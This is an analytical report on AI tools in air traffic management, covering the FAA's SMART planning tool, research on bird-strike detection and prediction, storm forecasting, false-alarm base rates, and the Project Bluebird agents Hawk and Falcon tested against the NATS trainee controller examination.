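The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) on 21 September 2026. It started with Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three airports that serve Washington.

The supplier is Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sold planning software to airlines. Its contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, as Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reported. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the contract covers both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services, the new main system for the FAA's national command centre, though news coverage often gives the full amount as the price of SMART. SMART is an addition to the main system, and the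 FAA put it into use while the main system was still in development.

Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, told NPR that the software uses over 200 data sources, including weather, congestion, winds and runway closures (KUNR, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*). It also takes in airline schedules and controller staffing. It uses these data to forecast where traffic will exceed capacity and to recommend routes and departure times that would avoid the problem. SMART resembles the company's airline product, Flyways. Air Traffic Technology International reported in 2024 that Flyways uses separate models to predict factors such as taxi times, runway choice and weather delays, and combines the results into a forecast of up to 12 hours.

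According to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, staff at a SMART operations centre check the recommendations day and night before sending them on, and local facilities can then reject them. SMART would probably be Level 1B, human assistance, on EASA's scale, which the FAA does not use.

According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, SMART is a "planning layer" alongside existing systems. It does not separate aircraft, which remains the responsibility of controllers. The "conflicts" it predicts are mostly clashes between schedules and capacity, such as too many flights due at one airport after a storm. A forecast that is wrong by five minutes can still be useful for that purpose but not for separation, because an aircraft at 480 knots covers 40 nautical miles in five minutes, eight times the usual minimum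 separation under radar.

A poor plan can still make separation harder. Suppose SMART predicts that a line of storms will stay west of a sector, and flow managers accept its advice to send 12 extra flights through. If the storms move east after the flights have departed, the sector's controller has more aircraft to keep apart in less usable airspace, even though the software was given no authority.

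### Objections and replies

Don Beyer, the Virginia congressman whose district includes Reagan National, objected before the launch that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. On launch day he called on the agency to suspend it immediately. Buckendorf replied that SMART "is not about automating air traffic control" and that a human traffic manager makes every decision. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

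These replies are convincing against the fear that software will steer aircraft into each other, but much weaker against the charge that SMART is unproven, because people can judge a recommendation well only if they have some idea of when the tool tends to be wrong. Beyer's position changed along these lines. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that by 2 October a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer nevertheless co-led a letter asking the FAA to pause SMART. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he asked for feedback from controllers and independently verified testing.

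The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, said that it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and therefore could not judge the effect on its members, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The FAA thus launched the tool without the union's help in finding recommendations that look efficient on a map but are awkward to handle in a busy sector, though this isn't evidence that SMART is unsafe. Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, called SMART "a step in the right direction" but thought the agency was exaggerating its benefits, particularly given the shortage of controllers.

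The two sides also give different accounts of preparation. In their letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers wrote that some frontline staff had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. According to Davis, officials told NewsNation that testing, training and assessments preceded the expansion beyond Washington. Both accounts could be true, since the lawmakers were writing about the September launch and the officials about the later expansion.

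The most useful questions in the lawmakers' letter include how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. The lawmakers also asked whether a specialist can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records such overrides. A facility's right to reject a recommendation is of limited use to someone who notices a problem an hour later, when the plan is already in effect and the weather has changed.

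Another group of Democrats worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. Hallucination usually refers to invented statements from generative AI, such as a chatbot. SMART uses predictive machine learning, so it probably wouldn't hallucinate in that sense. But it could still produce a precise and badly wrong forecast, especially in weather unlike its training data.

### SMART since October

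On 13 October, a group of 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate SMART and the flow system it belongs to. They wanted it to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments and find out whether the FAA had measurable reliability standards, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

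On 10 November, day 50 of a planned 90-day evaluation, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). The agency said the tool had by then helped to reroute 180 flights. On average, each arrived 10 minutes sooner and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel.

Those figures amount to between three and four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time in total. They suggest staff found some of the advice worth following. But the FAA's statement, as reported in AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, includes only successes. Without the number of recommendations staff rejected, it is impossible to tell whether they were exercising judgement or accepting nearly everything. The average saving also depends on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route.

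Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for several hours. The agency ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That is a good reason to believe SMART did not start the failure, but it doesn't establish whether SMART's own data feeds and forecasts remained usable during the failure, which is more relevant to degraded modes.

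Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to Bedford on 24 November that they had still received no substantive evidence of validation before the expansion. They asked what data the FAA had used and what would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. CNA reported that the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

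Bedford appeared before a House subcommittee on 1 December, when the 90-day period was due to end on 20 December. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded the tool because users wanted to try it on routes outside the Washington area. Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that a safety officer was part of the project and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmark. Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, said that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, labour groups should be confirming it, but "we are hearing the opposite".

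Bedford also gave the most specific public example of SMART's value in bad weather. A storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather information indicated, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find routes around it. The claim is plausible but hypothetical. The FAA could test it by replaying the data available that day, hour by hour, and comparing SMART's forecasts with the storm's actual path. A fair test would include other fast-moving storms, including some where SMART's advice would have made matters worse.

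### What operating records can measure

Everyday operation provides good evidence of a system's availability (the share of time it works), whether people use its output, and how often its alerts are a nuisance. Laboratory tests predict nuisance alerts poorly because the rate depends on local habits and layout. Suppose an airport handles 1,000 take-offs and landings a day, and its AI gives one false runway warning for every 1,000. Controllers then get about 30 false warnings a month. If a real conflict occurs once a month, only about one warning in 31 is true, even if the AI detects every conflict.

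The same airport would need decades to measure how often the AI misses a conflict. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 100, it would need about 300 conflicts in a row without a miss, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 0.05. At one conflict a month, this would take 25 years. If fog covers the airport 2% of the time and conflicts are no more common in fog, showing the same for fog alone would take 1,250 years.

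Similarly, even if none of SMART's 180 reroutes had caused a problem and all had taken place under similar conditions, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 1 in 60 at the same level of confidence. Nationwide use will quickly produce more reroutes, but mostly on ordinary days. A small share will take place during severe storms, and a much smaller share when weather and surveillance data fail at the same time.

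Airports and agencies can test these systems without waiting for rare events. An airport can drive a vehicle repeatedly along a closed runway in fog and count how often the system detects it. Engineers can delete or delay some of SMART's 200 data streams in a replay and check whether the software warns its users. These tests would measure how the software performs, but not whether a busy controller or flow manager notices the warning and has a workable alternative.

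The public figures for SMART do not include rejected recommendations, forecast errors in severe weather or results when data were missing. By the hearing on 1 December, the FAA had not publicly named the benchmarks for its evaluation. The most useful data on the airport systems would be missed objects and false alerts at each level of visibility, and a log of what controllers saw and did after a camera, radar or network link failed. The press accounts of Heathrow, Changi and Hong Kong contain none of this data.

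## Tests of AI on bird hazards and severe weather

An airport may wait decades for enough rare events to measure how often its AI misses one, but researchers can test a model on hundreds of recorded or simulated events in an afternoon. Bird hazards involve three tasks: detecting the birds, predicting whether an aircraft will hit them, and handling the aircraft if it does. Researchers have tested AI on the first two. The most useful evidence on the third comes from two accidents in which controllers handled damaged aircraft without AI.

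### Detecting and identifying birds

Avian radar can detect a single bird. According to a briefing by Ohio University (2016), the FAA requires such a radar to detect a reference bird, roughly the size of a crow, in moderate clutter with 90% confidence out to 1 nautical mile and 75% confidence out to 3. The radar must also update at least every 5 seconds. In that time, a pigeon flies less than 100 metres and an airliner taking off covers nearly 400. A radar at a working airport may perform better or worse than this specification.

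Avian radar can sort birds by size but cannot identify their species, which affects how they fly. In *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety*, Sabziyan Varnousfaderani, Shihab and King (2026) tried to identify species from photographs using a convolutional neural network, a common type of network for images. They started with the 33 species most often involved in American bird strikes, dropped six for lack of pictures and merged three pairs that look alike. The resulting 24 bird classes and one aircraft class had 200 images each: 160 for training, 20 for choosing the best version of the network and 20 for the final test.

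The network classified 92.8% of the 500 test images correctly. An alternative design first separated birds from aircraft, then estimated the bird's size, and finally identified its species. It scored lower, at 90.8%, because the last stage can't correct a mistake about size. The single network recognised all 20 Canada geese, but 20 pictures are too few to rule out a true miss rate of about 14%.

The photographs of birds came from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, so somebody had already found each bird and pointed a camera at it, whereas an airport camera has to find the bird first. If the airport camera's image were 3,840 pixels wide and covered 60 degrees, a goose with a wingspan of 1.5 metres would span less than one pixel at 3 nautical miles. A zoom lens that narrowed the view to 2 degrees would make the goose about 30 pixels wide, but the camera would then need a radar to direct it. The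 researchers recommend combining cameras with radar.

To test how bad weather would affect the camera, they also drew artificial rain and snow on the test pictures. They used separate networks for large, medium and small birds, and these networks had scored between 92.9% and 97.6% on clean pictures. With snow at a setting of 5%, all three stayed above 89%. At 50%, accuracy fell to 46.8% for large birds, 31.7% for medium ones and 50.7% for small ones. Darkening the pictures made little difference.

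In the heaviest simulated rain, accuracy was 59.1%, 59.6% and 60.7%. The paper gives the same three figures for the strongest electronic noise in the camera, so one set is probably a copying error. The settings don't correspond to any measured rate of rainfall or snowfall, so this test can't establish how heavy rain or snow must be before an airport should stop trusting the camera.

The evidence on flocks is weaker still. The researchers made their flock pictures by copying a single pigeon many times onto a blue background, whereas real birds overlap, differ in shape and often fly in front of clouds. A network given these pictures chose the correct range of flock size, out of five, in 85% of cases, but in only 67% for flocks of 61 to 80 birds.

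### Predicting a pigeon's path

Sabziyan Varnousfaderani and Shihab (2023), in *Bird Movement Prediction Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks to Prevent Bird Strikes*, trained a model to predict a pigeon's flight path. The model was a long short-term memory network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. It used five minutes of the bird's positions to predict its next 30 seconds of movement. The researchers chose five minutes because avian radar can usually follow a bird for only three to six minutes, and 30 seconds because a Boeing 737 needs about that long to reach take-off speed on the runway they modelled in Cleveland.

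The researchers used 14,400 pigeon positions, recorded one per second over four hours, from MoveBank, a public database of animal movements. They compared four versions of the network on five test sets. The average error was between 13 and 99 metres, measured separately for latitude and longitude. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data, was off by more than 5,600 metres in latitude.

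A prediction can be wrong in both latitude and longitude, so the total error in a bird's position can be larger than either error alone. In the first test set, the simplest network's average error was about 74 metres in each direction, which puts the bird at least 105 metres from its predicted position on average. The same calculation gives at least 39 metres for that network's best test set.

The straight-line regression was also easy to beat, because it fitted one line to hours of flight and ignored where the bird was at the moment of the forecast. The pigeon in the paper's sample data flew at about 17 metres a second, so even a forecast that it would not move would be wrong by only about 500 metres after 30 seconds. A fairer comparison would assume that the bird keeps its current speed and heading, as a simple radar tracker does, but the researchers did not report one.

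To show how controllers might use the forecasts of bird movement, researchers simulated a Boeing 737 departure that was going to hit a pigeon. Delaying the take-off by four seconds avoided the collision. But a pigeon flies only about 70 metres in that time, which is within the forecast's typical error, so the delay could also turn a near miss into a strike. Controllers would also struggle to time a take-off that precisely, because crews take several seconds to respond to a clearance. The model does not account for altitude either, so a pigeon high above the runway would count as a collision.

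Shihab advises delaying an aircraft that is still on the ground and changing the heading or climb rate of one that is airborne, according to Dropbox's *How AI could make air travel safer, smarter, and smoother* (2024). The article credits the model with 60-second forecasts and "95 percent accuracy", but the paper describes 30-second forecasts and does not include that accuracy figure.

A 30-second prediction made at the start of the take-off run covers little more than the aircraft's time on the runway. US Airways flight 1549 struck geese about a minute and a half after take-off, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. To warn the controller before that aircraft started to roll, a model would have needed to predict the flock's path about two minutes ahead, giving its errors four times as long to grow.

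### From a prediction to a delayed take-off

*The Efficacy of Operational Bird Strike Prevention* (2021) describes software, designed by researchers at Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), that would advise tower controllers to delay departures. The software divides the airspace into blocks 1,000 metres wide and 100 metres high, and considers only birds in or next to the blocks that the departing aircraft will cross. It compares their paths with the aircraft's 20 times for every second of flight. If a bird and the aircraft would come too close, it delays the take-off by at least five seconds.

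In an early check on 252 combinations of flight schedules and bird movements, the software prevented 97% of strikes and gave two unnecessary warnings for every 100 strikes. The researchers assumed perfect knowledge of where each bird would fly, to find out the most that such a system could achieve. The errors came from small gaps between the points at which the software compared the paths.

Real forecasts are much less precise than the software requires. The software draws a protected zone with a radius of about 20 metres around an Airbus A320, but the simplest pigeon model had an average error of at least 39 to 105 metres. Designers could enlarge the zone to allow for the error, but a zone with five times the radius covers 25 times the area, so far more harmless birds would set off a warning.

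In *The Missing Piece*, Metz and de Cuba (2025) summarised a larger set of 108,000 simulations. A version that delayed aircraft only for the riskiest birds preserved the airport's capacity, but the researchers concluded that they needed a better prediction model to make flying safer. They planned one that would use avian radar tracks to predict up to five minutes ahead.

In a simulator trial, ten controllers from Germany, Austria and Poland received bird warnings. The reported benefits included lower workload and better awareness of the situation, but with the birds displayed on the screen, average workload fell by only 7% and self-rated awareness rose by only 3%. Neither change was statistically significant. The controllers all went through the test conditions in the same order, so practice might explain the gains. They also expected birds, which makes the trial a poor test of whether a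 controller would notice a warning after months without one.

Airports still mostly try to keep birds away from aircraft. *Aviation Stakeholder Management Of Bird Strike Risks* (Nohara and Dolbeer, 2026), presented at a conference in August 2026, still called managing the aircraft instead "a paradigm shift". The slides come from Accipiter Radar, which makes avian radars and would benefit from such a shift.

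### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 took off from LaGuardia, flew into a flock of geese at about 2,750 feet and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew ditched in the Hudson River about 8.5 miles from the airport (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2010). All 155 people aboard got out, five of them with serious injuries.

The departure controller had set his display to show only correlated primary radar echoes, which the computer had matched to a track. Displaying the rest would have covered the screen with clutter. He also could not have told whether an extra echo was a bird, a boat or rain, according to the investigators' text reprinted in NTSB's *Sully's Challenge*. FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) records that the investigators judged his choice appropriate. Software that could reliably distinguish geese from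 boats would have given him information he could not get from the raw echoes.

The controller, Patrick Harten, learned of the bird strike by radio, less than two minutes after the crew said goodbye to the tower. The Los Angeles Times (2009) published the exchanges. The crew reported that they had lost both engines and were turning back, and a controller at the approach control centre told LaGuardia, "Stop your departures, we got an emergency returning." When the crew said they could not return and might end up in the Hudson, controllers tried to arrange a landing at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, and Harten gave the crew a right turn towards it.

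The aircraft was in the water about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds. In that time, the controllers stopped traffic at one airport and switched to another when the first plan failed. AI might have helped by immediately calculating which runways the aircraft could still reach. A computer can do this easily, but only after someone enters that both engines have failed, which radar does not measure. If the AI had assumed some remaining thrust, it might have kept recommending LaGuardia after the crew had ruled it out. The crew had the best information about their aircraft, and the controllers improved their plan by listening to them.

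### Jeju Air 2216

Jeju Air flight 2216 crashed at Muan, in South Korea, on 29 December 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard. The Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:54:43 | The crew first contacts the tower about landing; the tower clears the aircraft to land on runway 01 |
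| 08:57:50 | The tower warns the crew of bird activity |
| 08:58:50 | Both flight recorders stop, with the aircraft at 498 feet |
| 08:58:56 | The crew declares an emergency after a bird strike during a go-around |
| 09:02:57 | The aircraft, having landed on its belly on runway 19, hits an embankment beyond the runway |

The tower's warning came 66 seconds before the emergency call. A model that could predict birds' movements a minute ahead would have raised the alarm at about the same time as the controller did. It might still have helped by giving the flock's position and height and showing whether a go-around would lead into it. The crew saw a group of birds during the approach, and a security camera filmed the aircraft close to birds during the go-around. Investigators later found feathers and blood in both engines, which a laboratory identified as from Baikal teal, a small duck.

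After the emergency call, the controllers had four minutes. They cleared the aircraft to land on the same runway from the opposite direction, according to Claims Journal's *South Korea's Preliminary Jeju Air Crash Report Focuses on Bird Strike* (2025). They also asked the fire brigade to move out before the aircraft touched down, according to officials in The Asia Business Daily's *Muan Airport Control Tower Contacts Fire Brigade Before Aircraft Fuselage Landing*. Calling the fire brigade early is one response that helps even when nobody yet knows what is wrong with the aircraft.

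When the preliminary report came out, investigators did not yet know why the landing gear and flaps were not extended, or why the crew did not fly a full circuit before landing. Both recorders had stopped before the emergency call, so the most important four minutes were missing. Anyone building a realistic test of an AI adviser from this accident would have to guess what was happening in the cockpit.

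### Testing a storm forecast

Snow in front of a lens makes it hard for AI to see what is there now, but storms also require it to predict where the weather will be in an hour or two and how many aircraft will be able to get past it. Dropbox describes an idea, in connection with the work of Ayush Pandey at the University of California, Merced, for a model that would learn from the instructions controllers give when they send aircraft around thunderstorms. The model would eventually check or propose such instructions itself. In 2024 the idea was still theoretical.

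Such a model would learn mostly from common storms, since those produce most of the instructions. If a controller sends an aircraft on a wide detour to avoid another aircraft, a model given only weather data will wrongly treat the detour as a response to the storm.

An average error can hide poor performance in severe weather. Suppose a tool predicts how many aircraft an airspace sector can accept each hour. It is wrong by 1 aircraft on 95 ordinary days and by 15 on five stormy days, so its average error is 1.7. A new AI tool is wrong by only half an aircraft on the ordinary days but by 20 on the stormy ones, so its average error is lower, at about 1.5. But it would let flow managers overload the sector more badly on stormy days, when they most need a forecast.

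Training a model to minimise squared error can also make it understate severe storms. Suppose a storm of strength 100 is equally likely to hit a northern or a southern route, but will not hit both. A model that forecasts the full storm on one route will be right half the time. When it is wrong, it is off by 100 on both routes, which gives a squared error of 20,000, so its average error is 10,000. A model that forecasts 50 on each route is always off by 50 on both, for a squared error of 5,000. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though a storm of strength 50 on both routes cannot happen. If flow managers close a route only when the forecast strength reaches 60, they will leave both routes open.

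A forecast that gives probabilities avoids this problem. If flow managers see "a 50% chance of a severe storm on each route", they know to prepare to close either one. They could hold a few departures on the ground until the storm's direction becomes clear.

A fair test would keep whole storms out of the training data. If researchers divide the data at random by the hour, the model may train on a storm at two o'clock and be tested on the same storm at three, which makes the test far too easy. They should also compare the model with a simple method that moves the current storm forward at its present speed, since that method is hard to beat over the first few minutes and tends to fail when storms grow or die out. Researchers should report the error for the worst storms separately, along with the consequences for controllers, such as late reroutes and sectors with too many aircraft.

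### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 1 of every 10,000 take-offs and landings, and a model catches 95% of these events and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other movements. In 100,000 movements there will be 10 events, and the model will catch about 9.5 of them. It will also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 106 will be true.

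A false-alarm rate therefore needs a clear denominator. The DLR and Delft check produced two unnecessary warnings for every 100 strikes, whereas the 1% here is a share of all movements without an event and produces more than 100 false alarms for every true one. Six weeks after the Hudson ditching, Margaret Gilligan of the FAA told a congressional hearing that many airports routinely have birds nearby and that nobody yet knew whether radar could provide alerts suitable for operational use, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

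Engineers can reduce the false alarms by raising the model's warning threshold, although the model will then miss more events, or by requiring two separate detections. The second and third rows below use invented rates to show the effect over the same 100,000 movements.

| Setting | Events caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
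| Original threshold | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| Higher threshold | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | About 1 in 14 |
| Two independent detections | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

Requiring two detections gives by far the best calculated result, but the calculation assumes that their errors are unrelated. Two sweeps of the same radar will often misread the same patch of rain in the same way. Errors from a radar and a camera are more independent, though snow can block the camera's view just when a radar detection needs to be confirmed.

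Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what controllers have to do about them. With one true alarm in 106, acting on every alarm is worthwhile if the event prevented would do more than 106 times as much harm as the response. Delaying a take-off by one minute easily meets that condition if it prevents the loss of both engines, but probably not if it prevents a swallow from hitting the nose. A one-minute delay for every alarm would add up to about 17 hours, or 0.6 seconds per movement.

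At a busy airport the total delay is longer, because one late departure delays the next. *The Efficacy of Operational Bird Strike Prevention* modelled a runway with 900 flights in 18 hours, or one every 72 seconds, and a minimum gap of 66 seconds. If the flights were evenly spaced, each would have only 6 seconds to spare. A one-minute delay to one flight would then delay the next nine as well, for a total of five and a half minutes including the first. At 500 flights a day, the next gap would absorb the whole delay. The researchers therefore found the delays tolerable except when the airport was near its capacity and birds were plentiful. They expected the system to stay workable even then if large birds and flocks were given priority, so reliable information about size is more valuable to a controller than the exact species.

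A false alarm can do more harm once an aircraft is airborne. Sending an arrival around when there are birds near the airport means applying high thrust and flying through low airspace where there may be more birds. A sudden turn after take-off can bring the aircraft closer to other traffic. A model may therefore be good enough to justify holding a departure for a minute but not turning an aircraft in flight.

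## AI agents examined as trainee controllers

Area controllers routinely turn aircraft, and a British research programme called Project Bluebird has built AI agents that do this in a simulator. The programme's partners are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They tested two agents with the examination NATS gives its own trainees, using a method called Machine Basic Training. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports the results.

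The agents choose instructions and send them without waiting for a person's approval. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a related Bluebird paper, places them between Levels 2 and 3 of the European scale. On its *Project Bluebird* page, NATS describes a more modest aim of agents that might one day advise controllers. The examination therefore tests whether software can do the job alone, not whether a controller could use its advice well.

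### The course and the examination

New NATS trainees spend five months on a basic course in area control. Besides classroom study, they work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, with staff playing the pilots. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors such as resilience after a mistake. Trainees who pass move on to advanced training, long before they control live traffic.

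To give software the same exercises, the researchers rebuilt them in a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the airspace and its traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how they checked the model by replaying the instructions that trainees had given in 31 practice exercises and comparing each aircraft's position with the college's record every six seconds. Instructors had advised that errors below 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically would hardly affect the conflicts in an exercise. The average errors were well below both limits, at about a quarter of a mile and less than 40 feet in the three examination exercises. In the worst of those three, 8% of aircraft exceeded a limit, and the researchers checked these by hand to make sure that no planned conflict had disappeared.

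Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked but could not see the examination exercises. An instructor watched the agent in three 30-minute runs and wrote a report on each, grading every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then used all three reports to judge each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, but a repeated flaw in technique often leads to failure, while a small isolated error rarely does.

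Because the grades depend on judgement, the researchers also tested whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. Kendall's W, which uses much the same information, was 0.64. Agreement was far better than chance, and instructors were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. The study calls the agreement strong, but it still seems low enough for a borderline grade to depend on which instructor gave it. Having an assessor read all three reports reduces that risk.

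### How Hawk and Falcon work

Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers built from interviews with controllers and discussions of practice exercises with instructors. It uses the main rules to detect and resolve conflicts. For example, if two aircraft need to swap levels, Hawk turns them onto headings that keep them horizontally apart while one climbs and the other descends. It then applies a second set of rules to shorten routes and bring aircraft to their cruising levels sooner.

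Falcon searches for a plan, whereas Hawk plans no further than the next instruction. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a list of waypoints and heights, makes many random variations of the list and scores them for efficiency. It then generates new variations close to the best ones and repeats the process. The plan must keep aircraft apart and deliver each one to the next sector at the agreed height. According to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), Falcon starts with the best path for a newly arrived aircraft, finds the aircraft in its way, then finds the aircraft in *their* way, and optimises all these paths together.

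An unusual situation would probably expose different weaknesses in the two designs. Hawk can respond at the next update, but only if one of its rules fits. Falcon can find solutions that no expert wrote down, but it relies on predictions of how each aircraft will fly. If an aircraft stopped climbing, Falcon might have to redo several linked plans at once. After the first round of tests, the project team wrote in an article published by CANSO that processing power, rather than method or logic, had held back one agent. This was probably Falcon, since its search needs much more computing than a decision tree.

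Procter and colleagues also asked controllers to watch both agents and comment aloud. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. This let the controllers diagnose particular faults, such as Hawk treating an aircraft as a hazard because it was catching up with another at 12 knots, which closes the gap by only one nautical mile every five minutes. Falcon also showed its complete plans, which controllers valued but found harder to follow ("it is a lot to interpret"). Because the controllers had no other task and never had to take over, their comments are good evidence that an attentive expert can recognise poor technique, but weaker evidence that a busy one would.

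### The grades

| Agent and date | Competencies judged satisfactory | Competencies judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, planning, controlling |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, planning, controlling | Safety |

Both agents failed in January. Three of Hawk's aircraft missed their agreed exit levels, one by so much that it affected two sectors above. Falcon's coordination was satisfactory from the start because its developers had made the exit conditions a constraint on every plan. But its efficient paths looked less like the techniques the college teaches, and instructors gave it lower marks for controlling.

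The developers then changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, move aircraft into position sooner and give more priority to exit levels. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed level, and the assessor noted that Hawk was now planning ahead. The study gives no second set of grades for Falcon.

Hawk's results may slightly overstate how much it improved. The study describes only three examination exercises, so Hawk apparently faced the same ones in both rounds, and by August its developers had read detailed reports on its mistakes. Their changes were general enough that they should help in other traffic too, but measuring how much would require new exercises.

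Safety remained unsatisfactory even though no two aircraft came closer than the separation minimum. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to *ensure* separation by Hawk, and several similar cases by Falcon.

### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Suppose aircraft A is flying level at 21,000 feet. Aircraft B is at 15,000 feet, needs to reach 25,000, and will cross A's path in five minutes. An agent predicts that B will climb at 2,000 feet a minute, so it clears B straight to 25,000 feet. If the prediction is right, B will be 4,000 feet above A when they cross, and a computer counting losses of separation will record none.

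But if B is heavy and climbs at only 1,200 feet a minute, it will reach 21,000 feet just as it meets A. Somebody can still prevent a collision by turning one of the aircraft, provided they notice the slow climb in time and the radio works.

The college teaches a safer method, in which the controller clears B only to 20,000 feet and lets it climb further once the two aircraft have passed. B stays at least 1,000 feet below A however slowly it climbs. Levelling off makes B's climb a little less efficient, but its safety no longer depends on anyone sending another instruction.

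Errors in predicted climb and descent are large enough to affect vertical separation. Pepper and colleagues tested their predictions on a week of real Boeing 737-800 descents. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 feet a minute for a standard model. Even the smaller error, if it persisted, would use up the 1,000-foot minimum separation in under two minutes.

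Ensured separation is especially valuable when a person has to take over from software. If an agent fails just after clearing B to 20,000 feet, the controller has time to work out what the traffic is doing, but if it fails after clearing B to 25,000 feet, the controller inherits a possible conflict and may have only a few minutes to find it. Hawk's one unsafe instruction had a similar weakness. The assessor noted "retrospective headings", which suggests that the agent created a risk with one instruction and removed it with later ones, so a failure in between would have left the risk in place.

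*Human-in-the-Loop Testing* describes ensured separation as safe regardless of weather, pilot response time or any other relevant uncertainty, but the example above assumes that A stays level. If A loses cabin pressure and descends rapidly, it will pass through B's height. Ensured separation protects against slow climbs and late or forgotten instructions, but a controller still has to deal with an aircraft that can't follow its clearance.

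Instructors' judgement also provides more information here than a count of losses of separation would. Each examination lasted 90 minutes in total, and if losses occurred at random, 90 minutes without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of two an hour. The assessor identified seven mistakes in Hawk's technique without waiting for any of them to cause a loss.

### What the examination left out

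The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course to keep. They wanted to preserve the core task of keeping aircraft apart and remove anything that would complicate the engineering without testing that task. Several of the parts they removed or simplified would matter most in a degraded mode. The first two columns of the table below come from the study's scope list.

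| Part of the job | In the examination | When it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling an aircraft without a transponder | The twin gave every such aircraft a transponder | Electrical failure on board |
| Checking the identity and reported height of aircraft from other control units | Left out | Swapped labels or false data |
| Allowing for wind | Partly covered; researchers could switch the wind off | Storms and strong winds at height |
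| Speaking on the radio and checking readbacks | Replaced by fixed text commands, with several allowed at once | A crowded frequency during an emergency |
| Negotiating with neighbouring sectors | Agreements fixed in advance | Traffic diverting around a storm or closed airport |
| Updating flight progress strips | Done automatically | Loss of the main display |

Because the simulator simplifies radio communication, an agent can instruct every aircraft at the same moment. This also leaves out the delay that would have affected Gariel and Feron's eight arrivals, so a plan that works in the simulator might come too late over a real radio.

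The examination excluded human factors, and the researchers describe translating them for machines as a critical part of their future work. One obvious equivalent of resilience would be whether an agent recovers well after giving a bad instruction. The examination also did not test a handover. The twin lets a controller take over individual aircraft, but the instructor only observed.

The list has no entry for emergencies, storms or failed surveillance. The closest entry is a requirement to react appropriately to situations that could become unsafe, which in these exercises mostly means two normally functioning aircraft on converging paths. Hawk's improved grades are therefore evidence of how it handles ordinary traffic with working equipment, but not of how it would handle a bird strike, a spoofed position or a frozen display.

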